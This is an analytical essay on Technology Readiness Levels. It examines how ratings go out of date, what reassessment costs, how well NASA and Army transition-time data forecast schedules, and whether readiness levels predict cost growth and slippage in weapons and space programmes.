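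If assessors applied the word "identical" strictly, almost nothing would reach level 9, since few products repeat exactly the same job. NASA's guide limits the problem by separating new technology from what it calls standard engineering. Assessors need not give a new design a level if it falls within the range of designs that have already worked in similar conditions, or if well-tested methods of analysis cover it. Structural design and circuit layout often count as standard engineering. Assessors still have to decide where that range ends, and Beauchamp and Frerking call this the crux of the debate between the two categories. Users share the concern, ranking changes of component or environment third among the 15 problems.

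Organisations add to the confusion when they use the same numbers for different scales. In *TRL Definition*, the Malaysian oil company Petronas' version of the scale, level 7 means that a production system is "field proven", whereas on NASA's scale a technology at level 7 is still a prototype. If a supplier moved from one industry to the other and kept its rating, the rating could be wrong by two levels. Bakke and Haskins recommend naming the scale along with the number, as in "level 7, NATO", and compare the danger with the mix-up of metric and imperial units that affected a NASA Mars orbiter.

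### How a level goes out of date

In statistics, a process is stationary if its probabilities do not change over time, as with rolls of a fair die. For readiness levels, stationarity would mean that a level 6 from 1995 represents the same evidence as a level 6 from 2026, and that a technology keeps the level it has reached. Anyone who uses old projects to estimate how long a new one will take relies on the same assumption.

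Bakke and Haskins write that a level "is not necessarily the same today, as it was in 1995", and propose research into how organisations' interpretations have changed. NASA's definitions of level 5 are an example. In 2013 the level required validation of a component or breadboard in a relevant environment. Beauchamp and Frerking's version requires a component or *brassboard*. Unlike a breadboard, which can lie flat on a laboratory table, a brassboard has to approximate the shape of the final product and withstand the relevant environment. A team that tested a flat circuit in a vacuum chamber might have earned a 5 under the old wording but only a 4 under the new one.

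A technology can also lose its readiness while the definitions stay the same. A supplier closes, the engineers who knew how to make a part retire, or a factory replaces the machine that made it. None of this would lower a rating that simply records the highest demonstration so far. To describe present readiness, assessors would have to count only the evidence that still applies:

*R*(*t*) = max *d*(*s*), for all *s* ≤ *t* whose evidence is still valid at time *t*,

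where *d*(*s*) is, as before, the level of the demonstration passed at time *s*. This maximum can fall.

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads, in this way. In 2009 GAO reported on the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, needed new Fogbank for the work, but it had kept few records of the 1980s process, and almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left. The resulting problems caused $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the modern process had removed from one ingredient an impurity that turned out to be essential.

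The warheads already in service still worked, but the new batches of Fogbank differed from the material in the old tests, so the warheads' long service record could not show that the new material would work. Until the engineers found the missing impurity, only the old material could correctly be called "proven". Defenders of the scale could reply that this was a failure of manufacturing, which has its own scale.

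A technology's job can change while the technology stays the same. Héder gives the example of encryption that becomes unsafe as computers get faster. The same happens to weapons when an opponent adapts. A decoy that fooled the missiles of 1990 may not fool today's, even if the factory still makes it perfectly. Assessors could treat the new threat as a new use and rate the decoy again, as NASA does with heritage hardware. But the change is hard to notice, because nobody has moved the decoy to a new vehicle or asked for a new design, either of which would prompt a review.

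In 2004, Ricardo Valerdi and Ron Kohl proposed that managers should consider obsolescence as well as immaturity when judging a technology's risk. As Bakke and Haskins summarise the argument, a programme may last for decades, during which newer technology changes both the requirements and the parts engineers would choose. A readiness level does not show this risk, so an old flight computer can be at level 9 while its maker is about to stop producing the chips.

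Assessors should probably record obsolescence separately rather than lower the level to reflect it. If they lowered an obsolete computer from 9 to 6, a manager might mistake it for a promising prototype and pay for more tests, when it would need a stock of spare chips or a replacement design.

### What reassessment can fix, and what it costs

Supporters of the scale can answer many of these objections by attaching a use and a date to each level and repeating the assessment when either no longer applies. A full entry might read "level 6 on NASA's 2020 definitions, for mapping methane from low orbit, assessed in March 2026 by a team independent of the developer". A reader would then know not to apply the rating to a Jupiter probe or rely on it ten years later.

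Existing guidance partly accounts for changes over time. According to GAO's guide, experts consider an assessment valid for only one to six months. Under ECSS (2017), the handbook of the European body that writes standards for space projects, if a technology develops a fault in orbit and has to be redesigned, engineers can't assign a level to the new version until assessors have reviewed it.

However, frequent reassessment is expensive. Reassessing ten critical technologies every six months over a five-year programme would take 100 ratings, and reassessing them every month would take 600. Each review repeats most of the original work, from choosing a team to writing the report. For a level 6 rating, ECSS expects a technical specification, an interface document, an analysis of the critical functions, two design files, a test specification and the test reports. It also asks for independent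 experts, who may be scarce in a specialised field. If the old evidence no longer applies, the developers also have to pay for new tests.

The amount of work in an assessment also depends on how much of the system the assessors cover. Some oil companies rate every piece of equipment, and a consultant told Olechowski and colleagues that the spreadsheets include "every nut and bolt". Assessors who rate only the critical technologies do far less work, but they could miss an ordinary part whose supplier has just closed.

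A cheaper approach is to reassess only when something relevant changes, such as a supplier, a requirement or an operating environment. Raytheon does this for design changes. If a new architecture brings in new subsystems or methods, the team has to check whether it has created new critical technologies. To extend the rule to suppliers, skills and threats, an organisation would need someone to track them for years after the developers had moved on.

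Reassessing a technology does little to reduce disagreement between assessors, and it can make a stable technology appear to change. Of the 40 repeated ratings, 26 changed between Townes's two rounds, although the summaries were the same. His raters had less evidence and training than a formal team, but any team's ratings will vary to some extent. When a second review lowers a technology from 6 to 5, managers need to see the reasons for both ratings before they conclude that it has gone backwards. Using the same assessors and written criteria would help, though an assessor who remembers the first rating may be reluctant to contradict it.

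Finding that a technology no longer meets its level also doesn't restore it to that level. A review of Fogbank in the 1990s might have warned officials that the knowledge of how to make it was disappearing, but they would still have had to pay people to keep making it, or at least to write down the process.

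## How long each step takes and whether past times carry over

The Global Positioning System (GPS) began with Sputnik, the first satellite. Researchers at an American physics laboratory found that they could work out its whole orbit from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, the change in frequency as it flew past. Frank McClure then pointed out that the method also worked in reverse, so a receiver could find its own position if the satellite's orbit was known. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) gives a timeline in which GPS took 22.7 years to get from that discovery to level 9.

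| Level | Event | Years to reach it | Years since the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discovery of the Doppler method | – | – |
| 2 | TRANSIT, the first navigation system in space | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | TIMATION, the first to work in three dimensions | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Successful tests of early Air Force and Navy satellites | 12.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Tests of receivers with simulated satellites | 14.1 | 2.0 |
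| 6 | Launch and testing of a first-generation GPS satellite | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 | Three second-generation satellites working with receivers | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | Enough satellites in orbit for initial service | 21.4 | 1.8 |
| 9 | Full service with 24 satellites | 22.7 | 1.3 |

These can't be plain calendar times, because Sputnik flew in 1957 and GPS reached full service in 1995, about 37 years later. Most of the discrepancy is in the last three steps, which took about 17 years by the calendar, counting from the first GPS satellite launch in 1978, but only 6.4 in the timeline. The result also depends on what counts as the technology. TRANSIT was a working navigation system, so its satellites could be at level 9 for their own job but level 2 for GPS.

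Crépin and colleagues compare Ford's voice-activated car controls, which took 16 years to get from level 3 to level 9, with GPS, which took 11.7. Ford kept the controls in early development for about ten years. It committed to them only in 1993, when fast processors and cheap memory had become available and drivers wanted more features with less distraction. A company that started the same project in 1993 might not have needed those ten years.

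To estimate a new technology's schedule from such histories, a planner has to assume stationarity. If *X*ₖ is again the time a technology takes to get from level *k* to the next, this means that, for any length of time *x*, the probability

P(*X*ₖ ≤ *x*)

is the same for the next technology as it was for past ones. It doesn't require every technology to take the same time, but it does let the planner treat the next technology as one more draw from the same pool. If 19 technologies have completed a step, the next is equally likely to come anywhere in a ranking of all 20, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will take longer than all the others. If the pool has changed, that calculation no longer holds.

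*Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) simulates schedules for weapons programmes from past readiness data.

### The NASA interviews and the Army plans

El-Khoury and Kenley rely mainly on a 1999 study for NASA by Peisen and colleagues, who asked NASA staff how long 19 aeronautical technologies had taken to mature. The technologies ranged from runway grooves to the tiltrotor. All 19 had reached at least level 6, and 12 had reached level 9. The published times give these medians and ranges, in years:

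| Step | Technologies | Median | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 to 3 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 3 to 4 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 to 5 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 6 to 7 | 12 | 1.25 | 0 | 8 |
| 7 to 8 | 12 | 1.35 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 to 9 | 12 | 1.0 | 0 | 11 |

The median time for each step is close to a year, but the ranges are very wide. An airport system called Surface Movement Advisor went from level 1 to level 9 in 3.4 years, while the tiltrotor took 47.

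Some of the times are rough guesses. Peisen and colleagues smoothed the figures when the people they interviewed couldn't remember exactly how long a step had taken, and some times are accurate only to the nearest year. One technology, a graphite-fibre bushing for engines, has a time of 1.9 years for each of the eight steps, probably because somebody remembered the total and divided it by eight.

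The sample also suffers from survivor bias, because it leaves out technologies that never reached level 6. Suppose ten teams try to take a technology from level 5 to level 6. Six succeed after two years each, and four give up after five years each. A survey of the successes would give a time of two years, although the ten teams together spent 32 years, or more than five years per success. Slow technologies are probably more likely to lose their funding, so the survivors' times may well be too short to use as a guide. El-Khoury and Kenley acknowledge that the data can't be used to forecast whether a programme will end early, but they see an advantage in not having to model unpredictable events such as budget cuts.

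Their second data set covers 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between fiscal years 2005 and 2009. It is much larger but of lower quality. Most of the technologies have times for only one or two steps, typically between levels 3 and 6. El-Khoury and Kenley read the dates from low-resolution charts, with errors of up to half a year. More seriously, the charts showed planned dates rather than actual ones. For one test, El-Khoury added random variation based on the record of past Pentagon projects. This makes the planned times as scattered as real ones, but it can't show how late any of the 582 technologies actually was.

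### Whether each step has its own typical length

In *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (2012), Kenley and El-Khoury used the NASA data to test whether the steps differ in length. They found that the steps from level 1 to 2 and from level 2 to 3 were each significantly shorter than the whole span from 1 to 3, and concluded that removing level 2 from the scale would lose information.

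This test can't show that the two steps differ from each other. A span is longer than either of its parts unless the other part takes no time, so the result would be the same if every step on the scale took a year. Comparing the two steps directly would be more informative. Their published averages, converted back from logarithms, are about 1.0 and 0.8 years, and a standard t-test on the figures finds no significant difference. El-Khoury's later test on the Army data has the same weakness, although its results were far more statistically significant.

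The 2014 paper's other main finding, that the spread of the remaining time drops sharply between levels 5 and 6, depends almost entirely on the tiltrotor, as the discussion of fixed order noted. Uncertainty also looks different as a share of the time remaining. For the 12 technologies that reached level 9, the published times give these figures:

| Level | Average time remaining (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
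|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 | 11.4 | 70% |
| 6 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 79% |
| 8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 138% |

A manager estimating the time remaining can expect a smaller error in years at level 8 than at level 1, mostly because less time is left. As a proportion of the time remaining, however, the error grew as these technologies moved up the scale.

### What early steps reveal about later ones

A planner might do better by looking at the technology's own record, since a sensor that has been slow to develop so far may stay slow. El-Khoury and Kenley tested this by calculating the correlation between the times taken for each pair of steps, using logarithms so that a few very long steps would not dominate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two values rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

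The times taken for the early steps were closely related. The correlation was 0.91 between the 2-to-3 and 3-to-4 steps, and 0.75 between the 1-to-2 and 3-to-4 steps. The 4-to-5 step had correlations of 0.67 and 0.64 with the two steps before it. But times for the last three steps were only weakly related to times for the first four. Of the 12 correlations between them, 11 were between −0.35 and 0.35. The exception was −0.61, between the first step and the last, which would mean that technologies that completed the first step quickly tended to take longer over the last. With only 12 technologies and so many pairs of steps, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

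A change of team may explain the break. Peisen and colleagues noted that after level 6 a technology often moves from a research laboratory to people developing an operational system. The new team has its own budget and skills, and its speed may have little to do with how quickly the researchers worked.

Smoothing could have produced some of the strong correlations between early steps. If a person remembers that two steps took three years in total and an interviewer records 1.5 years for each, the two times will match regardless of how long each step really took. In the published data, the steps from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 have the highest correlation, 0.91, and their times are identical for 13 of the 19 technologies. Some of these matches may be real, since many times are round numbers such as one year, but the correlation probably overstates how regular development was.

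### How much the past improves a forecast

El-Khoury also tested whether these relationships could improve forecasts. He compared about a dozen methods. Some gave every technology the same estimate for a step, such as the median. Others extrapolated from the technology's own earlier steps, or used the other technologies to estimate how early steps relate to later ones. He gave each method the times of a technology's first few steps, used it to forecast the rest, and combined the errors into a single score.

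The best method was a bounded autoregression, which predicts each later step from the earlier ones and keeps the forecast within limits. Its error was 11.2, about 15 per cent lower than the 13.2 for the median, the best of the fixed estimates. Without the limits, autoregression was among the worst methods. Most of the other methods beat the fixed estimates up to about level 5 but did worse than them on later steps.

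One published series of forecasts, for an electrical de-icing system, shows the difficulty of predicting how long a step will take from the times of earlier steps. The step from level 6 to level 7 took six years. The forecast was 1.2 years when only the first step's time was known, and 4.3 years when the first five were known.

An improvement of 15 per cent would be useful if it held for new technologies, but El-Khoury and Kenley warn that it may be due to luck or to peculiarities of this sample. Choosing the best of a dozen methods on a small sample also tends to exaggerate that method's advantage. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest using the median until someone tests the methods on more data.

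They recommend the bootstrap to show how uncertain the median is. An analyst randomly draws a new sample from the old one, allowing repeats, and takes its median. The spread of the medians after thousands of repetitions gives a confidence interval. They also describe a simpler method, which ranks the 19 times and takes the fifth and the fifteenth as the ends of a 95 per cent interval. For the step from level 5 to 6, the interval runs from 0.5 to 2 years.

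This interval is a range for the median, but planners could easily misread it as a forecast for their own project. Seven of the 19 technologies fell outside it, including the tiltrotor, which took 22 years. A manager who relied on the interval to promise the step within two years would have been wrong for three of the 19.

### Comparing NASA with the Energy Department

Crépin and colleagues compared NASA's transition times with those of 25 technologies that the US Department of Energy had developed to stabilise nuclear materials left over from weapons production. They concluded that the times were very similar, and that analysts could use the same data and models across many industries.

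Their method weakens this result considerably. The Energy Department had rated its technologies on a different maturity scale, so Crépin and colleagues first had to convert the ratings into readiness levels. They tried 33 methods of conversion and chose between them partly by how well the resulting times matched NASA's. The close match therefore isn't independent evidence that the two fields develop technology at the same speed. They also recognise that failing to find a statistical difference between two groups doesn't show that they are the same.

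Their tests covered only the times from levels 5 and 6 to level 7. El-Khoury and Kenley later gave the step from 4 to 5 as an example of the similarity, but the 2012 paper had deliberately left level 4 out of its tests because that level hardly existed in the nuclear projects. Level 7 also meant something different in the two sets of data. The nuclear technologies were one-of-a-kind prototypes that went straight into use, so Crépin and colleagues treated level 7 as the end of development. For a NASA technology, level 7 was a prototype demonstration, and two more levels followed it.

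### Newer records from NASA

The 1999 data can't show whether development has become faster or slower, because the published table gives the length of each step but not when it happened. Other evidence suggests such times can change a great deal. Between 1965 and 1994, the time the Pentagon took to develop a major system rose by about 80 per cent.

A much larger and more recent source is a NASA database of more than 2,900 technology projects. In *Parametric Cost and Schedule Modeling for Early Technology Development*, Alexander (2018) found 395 projects there that had gained at least one level and had usable start and end dates. Over a third of the available records showed no gain. He could not tell whether the records included every failed project, but that share gives some idea of how many projects are left out when a sample includes only successes.

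For most steps, the median project that advanced one level took about three years, compared with about one year in the 1999 interviews. Peisen and colleagues asked in those interviews how long a technology took to reach the next level, whereas Alexander measured how long a project lasted, so the difference doesn't mean that NASA had become three times slower. A project may reach its target early and continue until its money runs out, and a technology may wait for years between projects.

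Projects that started at level 2 show how little the duration depended on the number of levels gained:

| Start and end level | Projects | Median duration (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 45 | 36 |
| 2 to 4 | 51 | 36 |
| 2 to 5 | 17 | 35 |
| 2 to 6 | 15 | 48 |

Gaining three levels took no longer than gaining one, and Alexander abandoned his attempt to predict duration from levels gained. The simplest explanation is that many of these projects had funding for about three years and achieved what they could in that time. Alexander likewise suggests that limited resources, budgets and politics may determine schedules more than technical factors do. The size of the thing being developed predicted duration somewhat better, though still weakly. Average durations rose from about 22 months for materials and small items of hardware to 51 months for whole systems. Average cost roughly tripled with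 each extra level gained, up to four.

The larger database does not help with the steps that were hardest to forecast, because only three of its 395 projects ended at level 8 or 9.

### Other fields and longer time scales

The choice of past cases can change an estimate more than the choice of statistical method. In the 1999 data, the median technology got from level 1 to level 4 in three years, and only one of the 19 took more than ten. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. His main example is neural networks. The first mathematical models of neurons appeared in 1943, the kind of artificial neuron used today became established in 1960, and today's large language models took about sixty more years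 of research.

These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Brooks describes major new ideas and counts the years of false starts, while many of NASA's technologies improved aircraft and engines that engineers already understood. A planner would have to decide which group a new technology resembles before using either estimate. Brooks's essay is weaker evidence than the NASA data, because he offers rules of thumb and well-known examples without assigning readiness levels or sampling systematically.

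Brooks's essay is more useful on what happens after a product works. He estimates that well-engineered software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption, even though copies cost nothing to make, because many businesses wait to see how others fare or don't want to change their practices. Work on Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, and nearly every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Transition times stop at level 9, so a planner predicting when a technology will be widely used has to estimate the adoption period separately.

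## Whether a readiness level predicts cost and delay

Past transition times give poor forecasts of how long a particular technology will take. A readiness level could still be useful if it helped managers identify which programmes were more likely to run late or over budget. Its predictive validity is how well it does this.

A good test would use levels that assessors recorded before anyone knew how the programmes would turn out, because a manager looking back on a failed programme may remember its technology as less mature than it seemed at the time. It would also need final costs and delivery dates, measured the same way for every programme. Forecasts based on the levels would have to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as assuming that every programme will overrun by the historical average. The best-known studies meet only some of these conditions.

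### Weapons programmes with mature and immature technology

The most quoted figures come from GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), an annual review of 62 American weapons programmes. GAO compared programmes whose critical technologies were all mature at the start of development with programmes that had at least one immature critical technology at that point. It defined "mature" as level 7, or level 6 for satellites, whose prototypes are hard to test in space. The table shows how far the latest estimates had risen above the first full estimates.

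| Measure | Mature technologies | Immature technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by programme cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by programme cost | Under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | 21% | 31% |
| Delay | Under 1 month | Over 20 months |

GAO's headline figures are weighted averages, and it gives the simple averages only in a footnote. With simple averages, the gap between the two groups shrinks from about 30 percentage points to 10 for unit cost, but grows from about 30 points to 49 for development cost.

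A weighted average mostly reflects the largest programmes. Among the 27 programmes with complete data, two made up 56 per cent of the original cost estimates. They were the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, and Future Combat Systems, an Army project to link vehicles, sensors and munitions in one network. The combined development costs of the 27 programmes rose by 33.5 per cent, more than the weighted average for either group, so GAO must have used different weights or a different set of programmes for its comparison.

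The sample was also smaller than the 62 programmes Olechowski and colleagues describe, because GAO had maturity data from the start of development for only 37. Since 16 per cent of those had fully mature technology, the mature group contained about six programmes at most. If one of the six had doubled its development costs, it would have added about 17 percentage points to the group's simple average cost growth. Olechowski and colleagues also write that programmes with mature technology "finished practically on time and on budget", but many of the programmes were still in development and could have run late or over budget afterwards.

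The programme offices supplied the readiness levels. GAO asked about ratings that looked doubtful but did not validate most of them. It also warned that it was not always possible to reconstruct how mature a weapon's technology had been many years earlier, so some of the ratings may reflect hindsight.

Two other comparisons support GAO's case a little. When GAO applied the Pentagon's lower standard of level 6, twice as many programmes qualified, and their development costs had grown by 8.4 per cent. That is between the figures for the level 7 group and the immature group, as one would expect if cost growth falls gradually as maturity rises. A year earlier, GAO had reviewed 52 programmes and found that development costs had grown by 4.8 per cent in those with mature technologies and 34.9 per cent in those with immature ones. The two reviews are only partly independent, because large weapons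 programmes last for many years and can appear in both.

A programme with mature technology can still run late and over cost. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an armoured vehicle for the Marines, had mature technologies and a stable design when pre-production tests showed that it was unreliable. The programme delayed production to improve the design, and by then the estimated cost per vehicle had risen by about a third. GAO called the link between knowledge and cost "real and predictable", but it also said its measures of knowledge left out some risks, such as unstable funding.

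### Evidence for delay but not for cost

Daniel Katz, a systems engineer, and several colleagues used GAO's records for a more formal analysis. In a preliminary version, *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters* (2012), Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi studied 32 weapon systems, eight each from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and joint programmes. They grouped the systems by the maturity of their technology and fitted a curve to each group's typical overrun between the start of the programme and its design review.

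Katz and colleagues judged the fit by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 means the model matches every data point, and 0 means it does no better than the overall average. The R² was 0.988 for delay and 0.991 for growth in unit cost. They concluded that technology maturity was correlated with both.

Katz, Sarkani and colleagues no longer found a link to cost in their full study, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity* (2015). They found that meeting the guidance on technology maturity affected only schedules. According to Olechowski and colleagues, the study covered 37 weapon systems and the effect on schedule was statistically significant. Katz's dissertation, which has the same title, reports results separately for the two official standards. It found that meeting GAO's standard affected schedules but not costs, and it found no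 evidence that meeting the Pentagon's standard affected either.

Immature technology may still affect cost, because costs vary so much between weapons that a study of 37 could easily miss a moderate effect. The two analyses also covered different periods, since the later one looked at the whole engineering and manufacturing phase. Even so, the R² of 0.99 in the preliminary work was a poor guide to the larger study's result.

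The 2015 study also found that design maturity, the share of engineering drawings ready to release to the manufacturer, affected both cost and schedule. Engineers usually assess it at the design review, about halfway through development, whereas a readiness level is available at the start, when a manager can still postpone the programme. A fair comparison of the two predictors would have to allow for the extra information available by the design review.

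A later GAO report compared programmes that had held a preliminary design review of the whole system before development began with those that had not. Unit costs fell by an average of 13.1 per cent in the first group and rose by 33.6 per cent in the second. To justify collecting readiness levels for predicting cost and delay, a researcher would have to show that they improve forecasts for programmes whose review dates are already known.

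### The NASA regression

A cost-weighted average level for each of 28 NASA programmes, of the kind described earlier, is the basis of the best-known formula linking readiness to delay. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, compared each programme's average level at the start with its schedule slippage:

slippage = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate × 100.

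A programme that planned to take four years and took six had a slippage of 50 per cent. Dubos and colleagues rounded every average level down, so that 4.62 became 4, on the grounds that the least mature components cause the delays. They then calculated the mean slippage at each level and fitted an exponential curve:

mean slippage = 8.29 × *e*^(−0.56*L*),

where *L* is the level and a result of 1 means 100 per cent. Each extra level multiplies the predicted slippage by *e*^(−0.56), or about 0.57, which is a reduction of 43 per cent. A similar curve fitted to the worst programme at each level gives the last column of the table.

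| Level at start | Observed mean slippage | Fitted mean | Fitted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The R² of 0.94 for the fit to the means is weaker evidence that levels predict delay than it looks, because it measures only how closely a curve with two adjustable numbers fits five averages. A straight line through the same averages has an R² of 0.90, so the data are barely enough to tell a curve from a line. Dubos and colleagues advised caution about the R² because they had only about six programmes per level.

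The averages also hide large differences between programmes that started at the same level. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule. At level 4, the others ranged up to about three times their planned duration. The variation among individual programmes has two parts:

total variance = variance between the levels' means + average variance within levels.

A curve fitted to the means ignores the variation among programmes at the same level, but a manager with a single programme faces that variation as well as the differences between levels. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the size of each. Dubos and colleagues take the standard deviation at each level to be a quarter of the range. If that is right, and each level had the same number of programmes, the level accounted for just under half of the total variance. But a quarter of the range suits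 samples of about thirty. In a sample of six from a bell curve, the range is usually only about two and a half standard deviations. Correcting for this reduces the level's share to about a quarter.

Averaging ordinal levels is open to objection, and it can also conceal a critical component that nobody has tested properly. If a component that accounts for 5 per cent of the cost is at level 3 and everything else is at level 8, the average is 7.75 and the programme counts as level 7. Dubos and colleagues say their results support GAO's advice to keep any technology below level 6 or 7 out of a programme. That advice concerns each critical technology separately, whereas their data show that programmes with a higher average slipped less.

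Slippage also depends on the original estimate. A programme planned for ten years that takes ten has no slippage, while one planned for four that takes six has slipped by half. Dubos and colleagues were surprised that some of the least mature programmes finished on time. They supposed that the planners had allowed generous margins, but had no data to check this. The formula may therefore reflect the planners' optimism as much as the difficulty of the technology.

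### Conrow's recalculations

Edmund Conrow, whose calibrated scale was described earlier, challenged the high R² values. El-Khoury and Kenley report three of his results. The first, from his 2011 paper on calibrating the levels, is an R² of 0.26 for his own regression of schedule change. He used data that Lee and Thomas had compiled on NASA programmes. Dubos and colleagues also took their 28 programmes from Lee and Thomas's work.

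The other two figures, 0.52 and 0.02, come from a 2009 paper in which Conrow repeated Dubos and colleagues' calculations. They are adjusted R² values, which correct for the tendency of any model to fit a small sample too well. For a model with one predictor and *n* data points,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2).

El-Khoury and Kenley do not explain why the two results differ so much, or which calculation each belongs to. The correction alone can't account for either result, because applying it to an R² of 0.94 with five data points gives 0.92. Conrow must have changed something else, perhaps by fitting the individual programmes instead of the five means.

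A forecaster who ignored the levels could predict that every programme would slip by the average amount. The next table shows how much using the levels would reduce the typical error, if each R² were correct.

| R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | 76% |
| 0.52 | 31% |
| 0.26 | 14% |
| 0.02 | 1% |

With an R² of 0.26, readiness levels would help a little with any one programme and would be more useful to an agency that runs many. If programmes starting at level 4 slipped by 78 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 50 points, a manager with one such programme could easily see a slippage of 30 or 130 per cent. For an agency with twenty of them, the standard deviation of the average would be 50/√20, or about 11 points, provided the delays were independent. The agency could budget for a large overall delay without knowing which programmes would cause it.

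Later in 2011, Conrow replied to Dubos and colleagues in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*. He used the same 28 programmes to examine their claims about schedule risk, the probability distribution of schedule changes and how to model those changes. The original fit and Conrow's recalculated figures both describe the programmes that supplied the data, so neither shows how well the formula would forecast a new set of programmes.

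### Whether a record of past tests can forecast anything

Many critics think the search for a formula is misguided because a readiness level records what developers have achieved, not how likely they are to succeed in future. El-Khoury and Kenley cite six earlier works that make this objection.

Records of the past can help forecast the future, so the objection is too strong if it rules this out. Life insurers use age to predict deaths, although age records only the years already lived. Age is related to the risk of death across a large population, but it is a poor guide to when one customer will die. A readiness level could similarly help predict cost and delay across many programmes, and the objection would then explain why programmes at the same level have such different outcomes.

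Kenley and El-Khoury give a reason to expect readiness levels to be related to cost and delay. They argue that because a technology passes through the levels in a fixed order, one at a higher level has fewer risky steps left.

Fewer steps would reduce the expected time remaining, but they would not by themselves reduce slippage, which is a percentage. Suppose that *n* steps remain, that each takes an average of *m* years with a standard deviation of *s* years, and that their durations are independent. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its average, is then

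*s*√*n* / (*nm*) = (*s*/*m*) / √*n*.

If *s* and *m* are equal, the error is 45 per cent of the remaining time with five steps left and 100 per cent with one. The error in years shrinks as a technology advances, but it grows as a proportion of the remaining time, as it did for NASA's aeronautical technologies. If the planner knew the average length of each step, mean slippage would be zero at every level.

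The argument can explain why slippage falls as the level rises in Dubos and colleagues' data if planners systematically underestimate the remaining steps, because a lower level then means more work missing from the schedule. Suppose planners schedule five years to build a satellite and allow no time for unfinished technology, and each remaining level adds three months. From level 4, the five steps to level 9 add fifteen months, a slippage of 25 per cent. From level 8, the one remaining step adds three months, or 5 per cent.

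If planners allowed for low readiness levels in their estimates, the relationship between level and slippage would weaken, although the technology would be no easier to develop. A study of a well-run agency might then find no relationship because its planners had already taken the levels into account.

Conrow also objects that risk combines the probability of a problem with its consequences, and a readiness level is at best a partial guide to the probability. El-Khoury and Kenley accept this objection. Two satellites might both have sensors at level 4, where one is a small research craft that can be launched whenever the sensor is ready, and the other is part of a large network whose ground stations and staff would have to wait. The sensors might be equally likely to be late, but a delay would cost the network far more. Conrow advised analysts never to use readiness levels alone in a risk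 assessment.

El-Khoury and Kenley therefore expect levels to predict the probability of cost growth better than its amount in dollars, with percentage growth somewhere in between, but they did not have enough data to test this. In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) used cost records from NASA missions and from instruments on a Mars rover to ask whether levels can help estimate the cost of getting a technology ready to fly. They noted that the steps between levels are unequal and can differ between technologies, so one cost formula may not suit every technology.

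### Programme type and other explanations

Programmes with immature technology usually differ from the rest in other ways. An ambitious new weapon tends to have more untried parts, more connections between them and more military services arguing over its requirements. Future Combat Systems had 18 components and relied on many outside projects, including new radios that had serious problems. It could have run late for any of these reasons, even if each of its critical technologies had been at level 7.

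An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that complex programmes run 50 per cent late and simple ones 10 per cent late, whatever the state of their technology. Suppose also that 80 per cent of programmes with mature technology are simple, compared with 20 per cent of those with immature technology. The mature group would then average 18 per cent late and the immature group 42 per cent. Readiness levels would predict delay quite well, yet making a complex programme wait for mature technology would not reduce its delay.

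This confounding matters less for forecasting. A budget official can treat a low level as a warning sign whether the cost and delay come from the technology or from the complexity that usually accompanies it. The confounding matters more for GAO's advice, because GAO wants the Pentagon to change the timing of programme starts. To isolate the effect of maturity, researchers would have to compare programmes of similar size and type, and a group of six mature programmes is too small to divide that way.

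Good management could also account for part of the difference. An official willing to wait for a technology to reach level 7 may also make more realistic estimates and refuse late changes to requirements. If so, a rule that forces a less careful official to wait would bring only some of the benefit.

Maturing a technology before starting a programme also takes time, which measures of slippage may leave out. Suppose a department starts a programme at level 4, plans for it to take seven years and finishes in ten. A more cautious department first spends three years maturing the same technology in a laboratory, then completes the programme in the planned seven years. Soldiers get the weapon after ten years either way, but slippage is 43 per cent with the early start and zero with the late one. GAO would still have good reasons to prefer the late start, because the department would not be paying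 a full development team during the laboratory work and could abandon the technology more cheaply.

Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi examined whether holding a formal readiness assessment was related to the quality of the system or the performance of the programme. They found no significant correlation, according to Olechowski and colleagues.

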